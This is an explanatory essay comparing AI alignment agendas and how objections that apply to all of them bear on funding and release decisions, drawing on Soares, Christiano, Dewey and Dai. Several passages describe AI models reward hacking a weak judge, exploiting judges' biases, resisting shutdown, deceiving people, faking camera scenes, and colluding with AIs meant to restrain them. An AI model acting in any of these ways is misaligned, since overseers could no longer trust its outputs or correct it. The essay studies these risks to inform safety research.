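# Comparing alignment research agendas when the strongest criticisms apply to all of them

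## Alignment research agendas and the objections they share

AI alignment is the field of research on how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want, including systems that may eventually exceed human ability. The work matters more as people hand consequential tasks to AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that such systems are so hard to supervise because of their pace, scale and opacity. Researchers disagree about the remedy, and the field has divided into research agendas, each with its own account of how people could make powerful AI safe.

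A shared objection is a criticism that applies to every agenda under comparison, though perhaps not with equal force. Suppose a foundation can fund only one of two proposals. One team wants AI systems to debate each other in front of a human judge. The other wants people to break hard tasks into small steps that AI assistants can carry out. A critic points out that both plans depend on human judgement, which is often wrong. The critic may well be right, but because the criticism counts against both proposals, it is unclear what the foundation should do about it. The foundation could turn down both, set the criticism aside and choose on other grounds, or spend the money on something else. The computer engineer Wei Dai and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued over a real case of this kind in 2017.

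### The agendas

The most widely used method is training on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. In the AI feedback variant, another AI system rates the outputs, guided by rules that people have written. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) calls the human version a default ingredient of today's large language models.

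In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. A judge, either a person or a weaker AI system, picks the winner, and training rewards the winning system. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than truths against an equally capable opponent, so that judges can decide questions they could not settle alone.

In iterated amplification, proposed by Paul Christiano, a person splits a hard task into easier parts, gives the parts to copies of an AI assistant and assembles the answers. Together, the person and the copies are more capable than one assistant. Developers then train a new assistant to imitate the whole arrangement and repeat the cycle with this better assistant. *An Introduction to the AI Alignment Landscape*, an overview by Nanda, who has since marked it as badly out of date, compares the process to taking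 two steps forward and one step back, because each round of imitation loses some of the ability gained through amplification.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the activity in a neural network represents, so that they can check or change what drives the network's behaviour instead of judging it by its outputs alone. In one technique, representation engineering, they show a model examples of a concept such as honesty, record the resulting pattern of activity, and strengthen or weaken that pattern to change what the model does.

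Highly reliable agent design began with theory. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California, set out to find a complete account of how an AI system should reason and decide, including how it should handle mathematical facts it lacks the time to work out. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* describes the aim as building agents that reason well and behave as intended "even in situations never envisioned by the programmers".

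Scientist AI is a plan to do without agents where possible. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system that explains observations and estimates how likely a statement is to be true, but pursues no goals of its own. Its proposed uses are as a tool for scientists, a guardrail that vets the actions of other AI systems, and an aid in research on safer superintelligence. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) formally sets out the current version of the plan, in which training never rewards the system for what happens in the world after it releases a prediction.

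Human judgement enters all of these plans somewhere. People rate outputs, pick winners and split up tasks. Interpretability researchers decide what a pattern of activity means and which patterns count as dangerous. A perfect theory of reasoning still needs someone to supply the goal. Scientist AI looks like an exception, since it has no rater to please, but its guardrail works by estimating the chance that an answer will lead to a harmful outcome, and according to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the system's designers decide which outcomes count as harmful. (LawZero is the organisation developing the idea.)

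### Unreliable humans, value drift and exploitable overseers

The simplest shared objection is that the human judgements and values an agenda relies on may be mistaken, inconsistent, or untested in new situations. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement". To measure how good that judgement is, they gave paid raters 3,957 questions of the sort an overseer might face, such as whether a model was lying or whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three, deciding by plurality vote, were right 62.5% of the time. The researchers had picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so the figure describes accuracy on hard cases, not human judgement in general.

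Value drift is a change over time in the values of people or AI systems that they would not have endorsed beforehand. For example, a team of raters might start using AI for most of their work, check a little less each month, and after a year prefer answers that need no checking at all. If developers then trained the next system on those ratings, it would cater to the new preference. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) makes a similar argument, predicting that training on raters whose thinking has degraded would produce systems that reward whatever conditions make oversight of them ineffective. This is a forecast, and it mixes a loss of skill with a change of values. Value drift in AI systems has received less attention than it might have. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for handling AI that matches highly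 skilled people across most mental work, left "goal drift" to future research.

Fixing the values in place at the start might not help. Nanda relays Christiano's worry that developers will train AI on measurable proxies for what people care about, and that by the time the proxies' faults appear, society may depend on the systems too heavily to make the needed adjustments. Nanda compares this to fossil fuels, which the world still struggles to give up even though their harms are now clear.

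An overseer is the person, group or AI system whose judgement trains or checks another AI system. An overseer is exploitable if a more capable system can learn to use its errors, for instance by being persuasive instead of right. Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because a system can learn the pattern in training, whereas random errors only make training noisy and slow. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using rewards from a weaker AI judge. The rewards went up while the share of correct answers went down, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. The researchers could see this only because the problems had an answer key, which they kept out of the training.

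In the same experiments, adding an AI critic to argue against each solution kept the judge accurate for much longer. But the critic could also fool the judge by writing at length. In early trials without a word limit, it won on almost every problem this way, and the researchers had to cap its criticisms at 150 words or fewer. Human judges can also be exploited. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) warn that an advanced debater could learn to exploit people's prior beliefs and biases, a failure that researchers call judge hacking.

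### One agenda or a whole class

Some good criticisms apply to one agenda but not to others. Debate, for example, depends on truth having the advantage in front of a human judge. If falsehoods turn out to be just as persuasive, that would undermine debate but not interpretability. Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition under which a technique has a non-negligible chance of not providing safety, and they call one like this a specific failure mode. A general failure mode affects a wide range of techniques, including ones that have little in common technically. For example, AI systems might generalize from their training in dangerous ways, such as by behaving well only in circumstances that resemble training. Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven techniques they examined could fail this way, with Scientist AI the exception. They note that their analysis is exploratory and was done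 on paper.

Whether an objection is shared depends on which agendas are being compared. Some techniques work only if checking a piece of work is substantially easier than producing it. In Dung and Mai's analysis, feedback training and debate both need this to be true, while iterated amplification and Scientist AI do not. Doubts about whether checking is easier therefore give a funder little help in choosing between feedback training and debate, but someone choosing between debate and iterated amplification could reasonably decide on those doubts alone.

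### What is there to decide?

People talk about weighing an objection as if there were one pair of scales. In practice they may be making any of three decisions.

Funders and research managers have to choose among unfinished approaches, so when an approach will be ready matters as much as how good it is. Shah and colleagues weighed approaches that could offer stronger theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time against more ad hoc ones that would be ready sooner. They found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030, so they concentrated on methods that fit easily into the way companies already train models.

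A developer with a finished method has to decide whether it is safe enough to use. Shah and colleagues would settle this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. An error here does far more harm than a bad grant, which wastes money and some years of work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that human approval does not indicate correctness on tasks that are hard to supervise, and that an overly optimistic assessment could lead a developer to release a misaligned system before anyone catches the mistake.

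Another decision is whether to put money or effort into this class of research at all, rather than into an outside option such as governance work or slowing AI development. People can leave alignment research for opposite reasons. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he believed current strategies will be enough and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. Someone who thought the shared objections were fatal might also quit, to lobby for a slowdown.

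Some invented numbers show how one criticism can affect these decisions differently. Suppose a funder gives a debate project a 10% chance of making a real difference, an amplification project 6%, and a governance project at the same price 7%. A critic then convinces the funder that unreliable humans halve the chances of both alignment projects, to 5% and 3%. Debate still beats amplification, but governance now beats both, which reverses the decision to fund alignment research at all. (This assumes that the criticism doesn't apply to the governance project, which is open to dispute, since officials may be unreliable too.) If the criticism had instead lowered debate to 2% and amplification only to 4%, the order of the agendas would have changed as well. None of these figures settles whether a finished system is fit for release, and a 5% chance of success that may justify a grant would be far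 too low to justify a release.

### Two standards and four positions

Many disagreements about shared objections stem from a disagreement about what kind of test an agenda should face. An agenda passes or fails an absolute standard regardless of the alternatives, while it meets a relative standard if it is better than the available alternatives. Suppose a buyer has narrowed the search to two used cars, and both have worn brakes. Both cars fail the roadworthiness inspection, which is an absolute standard. Judged by the relative standard of which car is the better buy, the brakes matter only if one set is more worn than the other. The buyer also has an outside option, which is to take the bus.

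Researchers and funders have given four main answers to the question of what a shared objection should do to a choice between agendas:

- An agenda must meet the hardest objection against it, and the fact that its rivals fail the same test is no defence.
- Agendas should compete with one another, and a shared objection matters to the choice only so far as it hurts one of them more.
- Funders should support a portfolio, a set of agendas chosen so that the whole does not depend on any one of them.
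- The shared problem itself should come first, through research on human judgement and oversight, or else the effort should go outside alignment research altogether.

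## The view that an agenda must answer the hardest objection

The argument for this absolute standard is that if one unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe, being the best of the plans that leave it unsolved is worth little. A twenty-metre rope is likewise no more useful than a ten-metre one in a well thirty metres deep.

The argument works only if every plan must eventually face the problem, the problem is enough to cause disaster on its own, and people have no time to repair their plan once the problem appears. If there were time for repairs, a developer could start with the best available plan and fix its faults as they appeared, so a ranking of plans would be useful. Where all three conditions hold, a ranking can hide the fact that every agenda is failing, because one of them will still come first.

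### Capabilities that generalize further than alignment

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, singled out one problem that he thought every workable plan would probably have to face. The problem is that an AI system's capabilities generalize further than its alignment. He expects some team eventually to train a system that becomes so good at subjects far from its training, such as bioengineering, that it threatens the whole world. He does not expect the good behaviour that the team trained into it to carry over in the same way. Soares calls this moment the sharp left turn. It need not involve an AI redesigning itself, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their own brains.

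His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants, partly by giving them hunger and a desire for sex. When humans became able to reason about reproduction, they kept these desires instead of adopting reproduction as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without reproducing.

Soares tells the same story about an imaginary AI company. Its staff train a system in video games to let certain characters switch it off, teach it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, and find that it answers moral questions as well as it answers other questions. They conclude that alignment was easy. Then the system becomes far more capable and starts to resist shutdown and to deceive people when deception helps.

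Soares argues that training a system to think accurately would last, while training it to pursue its developers' goals would fall apart. Many different tasks reward the same habits of accurate thinking, just as the same arithmetic applies to different piles of apples, so a system that learns some of these habits tends to pick up the rest. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers intended, because accurate thinking is useful for almost any goal. And since a system can achieve most goals more easily if nobody switches it off, better thinking works against any training to accept shutdown.

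A plan passes Soares's test if it offers a way to keep a system aligned through the sharp left turn, or to align it afterwards. Soares considers it silly to seek proofs of safety, and would call a system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Soares believes that aiming an AI at any chosen goal is harder than choosing the goal, so he would not consider unreliable humans the hardest objection. His worry is closer to the dangerous generalization that Dung and Mai count as a general failure mode. Someone who thought human values were the harder part would test plans against a different objection, and different plans might pass.

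### The verdicts

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022), Soares applied his test to more than a dozen plans. He wrote most of the reviews as dialogues with imaginary versions of the researchers. He warned that he was probably misunderstanding some of the proposals, and he had not checked most of the dialogues with the researchers themselves.

One of the plans was truthful AI, which Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had proposed. In a dialogue Soares imagines, Cotton-Barratt says that if developers could train AI systems to be truthful, they could ask a system whether it was plotting to deceive them. Soares replies that this assumes developers can make a very capable system keep to any chosen goal. Nobody knows how to build one that reliably makes as much diamond as possible, even though diamond is only carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Truth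 is harder to define than diamond, because the definition has to settle questions such as which ways of simplifying an answer count as manipulation.

The real Cotton-Barratt replied in a comment on the review that he and his co-authors had never intended truthful AI to solve the hard part of alignment. They hoped it would leave society better placed to deal with hard challenges and draw new people into related work. He added that he could not yet see the hard part clearly, and that people who tackled it directly too early might do work that missed the point.

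Eliciting latent knowledge is a proposal from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano's organisation. Developers would train a second system, a reporter, to reveal what the main AI knows, including whether it is contemplating deception. They could then train the bad behaviour away. Soares thinks this could fail in two ways. The AI might gain its new abilities outside the training process, much as humans gained most of their technology from culture rather than from their genes, and more training might then be a poor way to correct it. Or its concepts might change so much that the reporter could no longer follow them. A reporter that did keep up would have to be very capable itself, and developers would then need a way to keep it honest.

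Under Eric Drexler's plan for AI services, people would use many narrow systems instead of one general one. Each would do a limited job, and none would have its own goals about the future. Soares expects that either these systems would be too weak to matter or one of them would be general enough to bring back the whole alignment problem. He classes the plan as an attempt to avoid the hard part.

Soares rates interpretability higher and wants people to put more effort into it, but he thinks it would solve the hard problem only if the tools kept working after the sharp left turn, the system had a design that people could aim at a chosen concept, and the tools gave people enough understanding to do the aiming. He doubts each of these. Researchers seem to him to be pursuing easier targets, and he expects their tools mainly to help some other plan.

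Soares was warmest about John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions. Wentworth suspects that the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so that very different minds will share many of them. People who understood why could perhaps find a concept inside an unfamiliar AI and make it the system's goal. Soares did not believe the key hypothesis and did not expect the research to succeed. He rated it slightly less likely to work than a wildly successful version of interpretability. He praised it because success would solve a large part of the problem. His test therefore measures what an agenda aims at, and a funder can learn little from it about the agenda's chance of success.

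A footnote in the review sorts the approaches roughly as follows:

| Soares's verdict | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Tries to solve part of the hard problem | About three lines of research that MIRI supported |
| Could help with the core difficulty if it succeeded far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Might make AI slightly safer if other research solved the core difficulty | Current interpretability, and concept extrapolation (getting an AI to notice when its training examples fit more than one goal) |
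| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | At least nine, including truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, AI services and political agreement between AI developers |

Everything in the top row had support from MIRI, Soares's own institute, so the row looks self-serving. Soares explained that MIRI funded, or offered to fund, almost everyone doing original work that he thought would help if it succeeded. He was not optimistic about this work either, and expected it to take a century at the pace of the previous decade.

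Soares's caveats make his review milder than its title suggests. He called a solution to this problem necessary but not sufficient, so a plan could pass and still be unsafe. He endorsed work on other real problems, and was glad that some people were looking for ways round this one. He objected to how the field divided its effort. He thought this problem was about as hard as others that scientists have mastered, but predicted "death by problem not assailed". One reader later suggested that the field might be slow to notice because alignment researchers, whose salaries and standing depend on the belief that their work is tractable, are badly placed to judge that it isn't.

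### Moving the hard part around

Wentworth has made the related complaint that many alignment proposals work like a shell game, moving the hard part from one component into another that nobody understands. Eliciting latent knowledge, as Soares describes it, would be an example, because the problem of keeping an AI honest reappears in the reporter. A funder could check a plan for this by asking, for each component, what would happen if it were misaligned.

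By contrast, Wentworth offered a deliberately simple plan. It assumes that researchers have excellent interpretability tools and that a capable AI contains a general search process, which takes a goal and looks for ways to achieve it. Researchers would find this process and the AI's own concept of what people want, then make that concept the search's goal. If this worked, they would no longer have to worry about which goal the system learned in training. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth did not think the plan robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

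One reader still preferred the complicated schemes because they benefit even from weak interpretability tools. For example, an AI in a debate might be able to prove only that certain neurons in its opponent are active, but it could use this to warn the judge that the opponent seems to be thinking about making pathogens. Wentworth's plan can't use such weak evidence. If good interpretability tools are never developed, the complicated schemes may be more valuable.

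### Christiano's worst-case method

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano used an absolute standard to guide his own research, not to rank other people's agendas. He wanted a training method for which nobody could tell a plausible story where the AI ends up strategically deceiving people and resisting correction. The method also had to be competitive, so that developers who used it would not fall behind those who didn't. He alternated between thinking of a method and thinking of a story in which it fails. One such story is enough to rule out a method, even if the events in it are strange, as long as they don't contradict anything known about the world.

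One series of examples starts with human feedback. An AI predicts what its cameras will show if it follows various plans, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan with the highest-rated video. In the failure story, the AI understands the world better than the raters do. It finds a plan to quietly gather resources and use them to show the cameras convincing fake scenes, which look better than any future it could really bring about. This is an instance of the general worry that overseers can be exploited, but Christiano has turned it into a specific sequence of events that a fix might interrupt.

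Iterated amplification is one such repair, since AI assistants could point out consequences that the raters missed. Christiano found a case in which it also fails. Suppose the AI's model of the world came from a search too large to split into pieces for the assistants. The model predicts events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, but the assistants cannot access those predictions, so nobody can tell that a plan involves hacking the cameras. Developers could avoid this problem by refusing to use the model, but they would lose out to competitors who used it.

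In a further repair, imitative generalization, developers search only among models of the world that a person could understand with help. Christiano objected by imagining an AI that predicts everything by simulating atoms and never needs human concepts. This scenario turned out to be contradictory, because a computer cannot run a detailed simulation of a world that includes the computer. But a less extreme version of the objection still held, in which the AI uses concepts alien to people, and he went back to looking for a repair.

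Christiano estimated a 25–50% chance of finding a method that survives. If he failed, he expected to learn something about why, perhaps by finding a simple case in which misalignment seems inevitable. He also wanted experimental work to continue in the meantime, partly because he thought there was roughly a 50% chance that theory would produce no big insights.

Rohin Shah, the first author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, raised the difficulty that a critic could offer the same failure story for any method, namely that people can never fully control what patterns of thought an AI learns. Christiano replied that this wasn't the kind of story he meant, because it doesn't describe how something bad happens. Under his rule, a critic can't dismiss every agenda at once by pointing out that humans are unreliable. The critic has to show how that unreliability would lead to disaster under each agenda,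 and those stories may differ in ways that help a funder choose.

### Disputes over the premise

Christiano made much the same demand of Soares. In a comment on the 2022 review, he argued that the sharp left turn was too vague to guide research, because Soares had not explained what a system would be computing as it became more capable or why this would defeat particular methods. Christiano considered several ways a system might gain abilities outside ordinary training, such as searching for good strategies internally or inventing better ways to think. He thought some of them posed real problems, but none seemed fatal to his approach. For instance, a system that was aligned up to that point would itself be trying to make its new ways of thinking safe.

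Wentworth objected that stating the problem concretely might be the hard part, in which case people who work only on what they can already state may never reach it. Christiano answered by comparing this to a cryptography engineer who is trying to stop attackers from secretly intercepting and altering messages between two people. A sceptic complains that the engineer is fiddling with one known attack when the real difficulty is that security is hard. Christiano thought the engineer had the better approach. If a deeper pattern lies behind the known attacks, the sceptic should be able to show it in a particular case.

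Shah planned to strengthen human oversight as far as possible, so that overseers could catch problems both in what an AI does and in how it reasons. Shah agreed with Soares that this would probably not help much with the kind of sharp left turn Soares described, but thought such a turn unlikely and preferred to work on more probable futures. Shah also considered evolution a weak guide, because no one was trying to make humans care about their number of descendants, whereas developers will be trying to give AI systems the right goals. Richard Ngo, another researcher whose approach had failed the test, gave Soares's view a probability of about 20%.

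It is hard to say what evidence would settle the matter. Language models answer moral questions well, but Soares does not count this against his view, because he expects systems to improve on such measures until the sharp left turn comes. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing AI systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify those levels in advance. He acknowledges that people who doubt him now may therefore keep doubting until it is too late.

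*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review from January 2025, weighed Soares's claim against the opposite one, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It traced part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how autonomous AI systems will be and how much people will supervise them. The review's conclusions were mostly pessimistic, but it suggested some approaches that might work. If the outcome does depend on supervision, developers have some influence over whether Soares's premise comes true.

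### Reasoning about the limit of capability

Dan Hendrycks and co-authors object to a kind of argument behind many absolute tests, in which a critic imagines an AI of unlimited ability, points out that it would defeat some safeguard, and concludes that the safeguard is worthless. They reply that safeguards can improve too. The gap between attack and defence matters, as does how fast each is improving, so it makes no sense to assume that the attacker's ability is unlimited while the defender's stays fixed.

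They also think the habit steers people away from useful work. Researchers who design only for a hypothetical superintelligence can't test their ideas on one, so they get little feedback on their progress. They may also neglect the weaker systems that will come first, some of which could be dangerous if they could design biological weapons. Computer security manages without guarantees. Nobody has proved that RSA encryption is unbreakable, and defenders generally settle for making attacks expensive. Hendrycks and co-authors would consider improving a system from 99.9% to 99.99% safe highly valuable, though someone who demanded a guarantee would reject both versions.

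These are good reasons not to judge every agenda by how it would fare against an all-powerful opponent. They have less force against Soares, who expects one system to pull far ahead of anything people could use to counter it. Hendrycks and co-authors concede that people should not expect to restrain a system far more intelligent than all others, and that AI systems assigned to restrain another might collude with it. They advise avoiding such an imbalance. That would make Soares's premise false, but it depends on capabilities rising gradually enough for the defenders to keep up.

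### When every plan fails

A developer can hold a finished system to an absolute standard and not release it if it fails. A safety case is a test of this sort. But a funder who rejects every agenda must still decide what to do with the money, even if the decision is to keep it.

Soares wants many more attempts at the hard problem, including ones he expects to fail. He would start to think the odds were favourable if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred such agendas that were fairly uncorrelated. A funder who agreed with him would support the agendas that aim at the problem and look for people who could start new ones, without having to be optimistic about any of them.

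The difficulty is that so few agendas passed in 2022. A funder with more money than those few could use would have to rank the failures after all, and the work that Soares thought might make AI slightly safer would be a natural place to start. Nor would leaving alignment research escape the test. Soares also applied it to political cooperation between AI developers, and concluded that cooperation would relieve the time pressure without solving the technical problem. (MIRI itself later turned to policy work.)

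How strictly to apply the test depends partly on how likely the premise is. Suppose there are two agendas. Agenda A has a 10% chance of making a real difference if there is no sharp left turn, and no chance if there is one. Agenda B aims at the hard problem and has a 3% chance either way. If *p* is the probability of a sharp left turn, A's overall chance is 10% × (1 − *p*), so B is better only when *p* is above 70%. At Ngo's estimate of 20%, A has an 8% chance and B has a 3% chance. A funder who was 90% sure of a sharp left turn would give A a 1% chance and choose B.

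This calculation assumes that nobody else is working on either agenda. Suppose instead that a hundred teams already pursue agendas like A, while hardly anyone pursues B. One more grant to A then adds only 2 percentage points if there is no sharp left turn, while a grant to B still adds 3, so B is the better choice whatever the value of *p*. Soares's complaint about neglect can therefore matter even to a funder who thinks he is probably wrong about the sharp left turn.

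## The view that agendas should be judged against one another

The case for judging agendas against one another is that a grant-maker funding alignment research usually chooses among unfinished proposals that all have serious problems. Learning that one proposal has a serious problem is little help without knowing whether the others have it too, and how badly.

The standard is hard to apply because someone has to decide which rivals to compare, whether two problems that look alike are really the same, and what to do when critics have examined one agenda much more closely than another. Researchers argued over all three questions in 2017, after the person who led AI safety research at a large funder publicly compared two agendas.

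### Dewey's assessment of agent design

In *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* (2017), Daniel Dewey estimated how much MIRI's theoretical research was likely to help. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had funded MIRI the year before despite stating strong reservations about its research. Highly reliable agent design covers questions such as how an AI system should act when other agents can predict its decisions, and how it could reason reliably about an agent that has too much computing power for it to simulate.

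Dewey and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down detailed arguments for this work. In the version he found most convincing, advanced AI will change the world enormously, and in many cases people will be unable to step in once a system is capable enough. Developers who have no satisfying account of how such a system should reason will make many mistakes when they design it, and even minor mistakes are likely to cause a catastrophe. Developers should therefore work out that account first. In the comments, Soares called this a decent summary and compared the mistakes he feared to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language should store text, which still causes security flaws.

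Dewey accepted much of this, but he doubted that the theory would ever apply to real systems and tentatively gave it a 25% chance. He knew of no one who had used a complete set of axioms of this kind to design or fix an AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered this a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

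Dewey was also troubled that few AI researchers had taken up the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that other technical research would do more to reduce the risks. Dewey considered whether outsiders had failed to understand MIRI, which was outside academia. He believed something like this had happened in philosophy, where he thought MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory that few professional philosophers had recognised. But the reviewers' descriptions of the AI papers seemed accurate to him, and AI researchers were taking an interest in other topics MIRI had proposed.

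These doubts left Dewey with a 20% chance that the theory, once mature, would significantly help people build aligned AI.

### From 20% to 10%

The 20% figure was conditional on researchers doing relatively little other alignment work. Dewey was about 75% confident that some of that other work, "learning to reason from humans", was more promising than MIRI's research. In this family of approaches, which drew heavily on Christiano's ideas, developers would train an AI system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could do something terrible only if it reached that decision through steps that people endorse. Dewey did not think it would need a perfect model of human judgement, because even a crude one should be enough to show that people do not want an AI to kill or manipulate them. He also liked that the approach suited existing machine learning. If it needed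 better theory, he thought failures in earlier systems would probably reveal this in time.

With the rival in the picture, Dewey lowered his figure for MIRI's research to around 10%, and he called this the "decision-relevant" number. He had not found a new fault in the theory. The lower number allows for the chance that someone else's work will make the theory unnecessary, much as a backup generator is worth less to a hospital with a dependable power supply. For every 20 cases in which MIRI's theory would have helped if it had the field almost to itself, Dewey's figures imply that other research would do the job in about 10. (He gave no formula for the reduction. The 75% is his confidence about which research looked better, not the chance that one would make the other redundant.)

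News about the rival agenda, learning to reason from humans, should therefore change the figure for MIRI. Dewey wrote that if he learned of significant problems with that agenda, he would become more pessimistic about technical alignment research in general but more optimistic that MIRI's theory would help. A flaw found only in the rival could therefore move the 10% back towards 20%, but a flaw in both agendas would lower the 20% as well, so the estimate for MIRI's theory might not rise at all.

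Dewey thought the work could be worth funding even at 10%. Other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it, so a grant would make a real difference if the work turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand with money alone, whereas other technical safety projects had taken up a lot of staff time. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from increasing the number of people who understood both machine learning and the risks of AI, and a theory that few AI researchers cared about was a poor way to attract them.

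He concluded that funders should support enough of this research to keep producing evidence about it and to give other AI researchers the chance to come across it. He thought MIRI's existing size was about right for that, and was ambivalent about funding its growth. He was also influenced by the disagreement of MIRI's staff, whose judgement he respected. He thought he should give their views more than a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his own.

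### An agenda that few people have criticised

Wei Dai wrote in the comments that it was "much too early" to mark MIRI's work down because of Christiano's approach. Dai considered the approach one of the most promising available, but suggested that it might look better than MIRI's only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Judging by what was online, it had received at most a tenth of the discussion that MIRI's had. Various people, including some at MIRI, had looked into it without writing down their criticisms, and Christiano seemed to be the only person working on it who could answer any.

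This criticism applies more to Dewey's second figure than to his first. He based the 20% on evidence about MIRI's own research, then lowered it to 10% because of a rival's strength. If critics had not yet found most of the rival's faults, he probably lowered it too far.

One commenter replied that the shortage of discussion should be considered for defences as well as criticisms, since Christiano had written far less in defence of his approach than MIRI had of its own. The commenter had objections to Christiano's approach and expected them to hold up, but still thought the approach was likely to be useful. Dai asked whether the commenter had written the objections down. The danger was that different people had thought of different objections, and that each had judged their own to be tolerable without knowing what the others had found.

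A method ecologists use to count fish in a lake can give a rough estimate of how many serious objections an agenda faces, including those nobody has found yet. Ecologists catch some fish, mark and release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Suppose two critics study an agenda independently and find six serious objections each. If four appear on both lists, the estimated total is 6 × 6 ÷ 4 = 9, and the critics have already found eight of them. If only one appears on both lists, the estimate is 36, and they have found just eleven. The method assumes that every objection is equally easy to find. Some are surely harder to find than others, so the true total is probably higher. A funder who paid for independent reviews of each agenda could compare these estimates instead of counting published objections.

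Dewey answered that he found Christiano's reasons for optimism more solid than MIRI's and much easier to understand. Dai suspected that the approach was easy to understand because so few people had attacked it. For example, suppose an overseer disapproves of a powerful but dangerous technique. A system trained to respect the overseer will avoid it, while less careful developers will use it and may pull ahead. Once a critic points this out, the approach's defenders have to explain how the careful system could keep up, and their defence becomes longer and more subtle. Dai thought MIRI had been through many more such conversations.

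Dai also found notes that Christiano had added to one of his own posts in 2016. In one of them, Christiano admitted that it was unclear whether a kind of learning his approach relied on was possible. Dai took this to mean that Christiano had come to see his approach as harder than he first thought. Dai wanted to be sure that Dewey had taken this change into account.

### Problems on both sides

Replying to Dai in the comments on Dewey's assessment, Christiano agreed that critics had given his own approach less attention. But he said it was also more concrete, since he was already writing code for it. This gave critics something definite to attack, which he thought might more than make up for the smaller amount of discussion. He also argued, with three examples, that many of the problems people had found in his approach would eventually turn up in MIRI's too.

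The first was induction, or predicting future observations from past ones. MIRI's theory starts from idealised methods such as Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the observations and gives more weight to shorter ones. A program that has predicted everything correctly so far might still fail badly in a new situation, and so might a trained neural network. Christiano expected the best remedies to work for both. Researchers might learn to inspect how a program or network makes its predictions, search for inputs that make it fail, or train several models and act only when they agree.

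Dai concluded instead that if Solomonoff induction has these faults, it is probably the wrong ideal, and theorists should look for a better one rather than add safeguards to it. Dai compared this to decision theory, where the sensible response to a theory that gives wrong answers in certain cases is to replace it rather than write an exception for each case.

Christiano's second example was breaking thought into steps, which iterated amplification depends on. He argued that MIRI's agenda also needs to break thought into steps, but steps simple enough to build into a computer, such as one logical deduction or one adjustment to a probability. Since a person can carry out any step that simple, a complete solution to MIRI's problem would also solve his, but a solution to his might not solve MIRI's.

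Dai couldn't see how this followed. MIRI wanted to design an agent that could safely use any amount of computing power and rewrite its own code without losing its goals. Christiano wanted to start with a person who has only a short time to think, and organise many copies of that person into something more capable. Suppose that, under MIRI's theory, an agent should search through its options for the one that scores highest on its utility function, a formula that gives every outcome a number. A person inside Christiano's scheme couldn't do this, because people don't have utility functions. Christiano explained his reasoning again, but Dai still found it unclear.

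The third example was defining human values. Christiano had published concrete definitions of what people would want after careful thought, and critics had disputed whether those definitions captured human values. MIRI's counterpart was coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Christiano believed it had escaped the same criticism only because it was vague. Dai agreed that the two agendas faced similar difficulties, but pointed out that several people, including Dai, had already criticised MIRI's idea for its vagueness.

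Dai argued that Christiano's examples had left out a way MIRI's research might help, which was by producing insights good enough to draw mainstream researchers away from designs they don't understand, or to give one careful project a decisive lead. Under Christiano's approach, a safe system would always have to keep pace with competitors who would use any technique that worked. Christiano answered that he preferred to keep pace but that his approach didn't require it. He argued that a fair comparison of two agendas should look at how hard it is to reach the same goal with each, since otherwise one can look easier just because its supporters are attempting less.

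Christiano thought that if the two agendas did share many problems, researchers should work on those before questions that mattered mainly to MIRI, such as decision theory. Dai agreed that this made sense. This position is close to the view that the shared problem should come first. Christiano still preferred this approach to theory in 2021, when he told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that he would rather work on a concrete problem until he saw exactly which piece of theory was missing. He said it is much harder to study something like optimization when nobody has specified what they need to know about it.

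### The funder's advisers

A commenter who broadly sided with Christiano offered what seemed a better version of Dai's worry. The commenter worried that Christiano's agenda was so similar to ordinary machine learning research that it might fail for reasons the whole field was overlooking.

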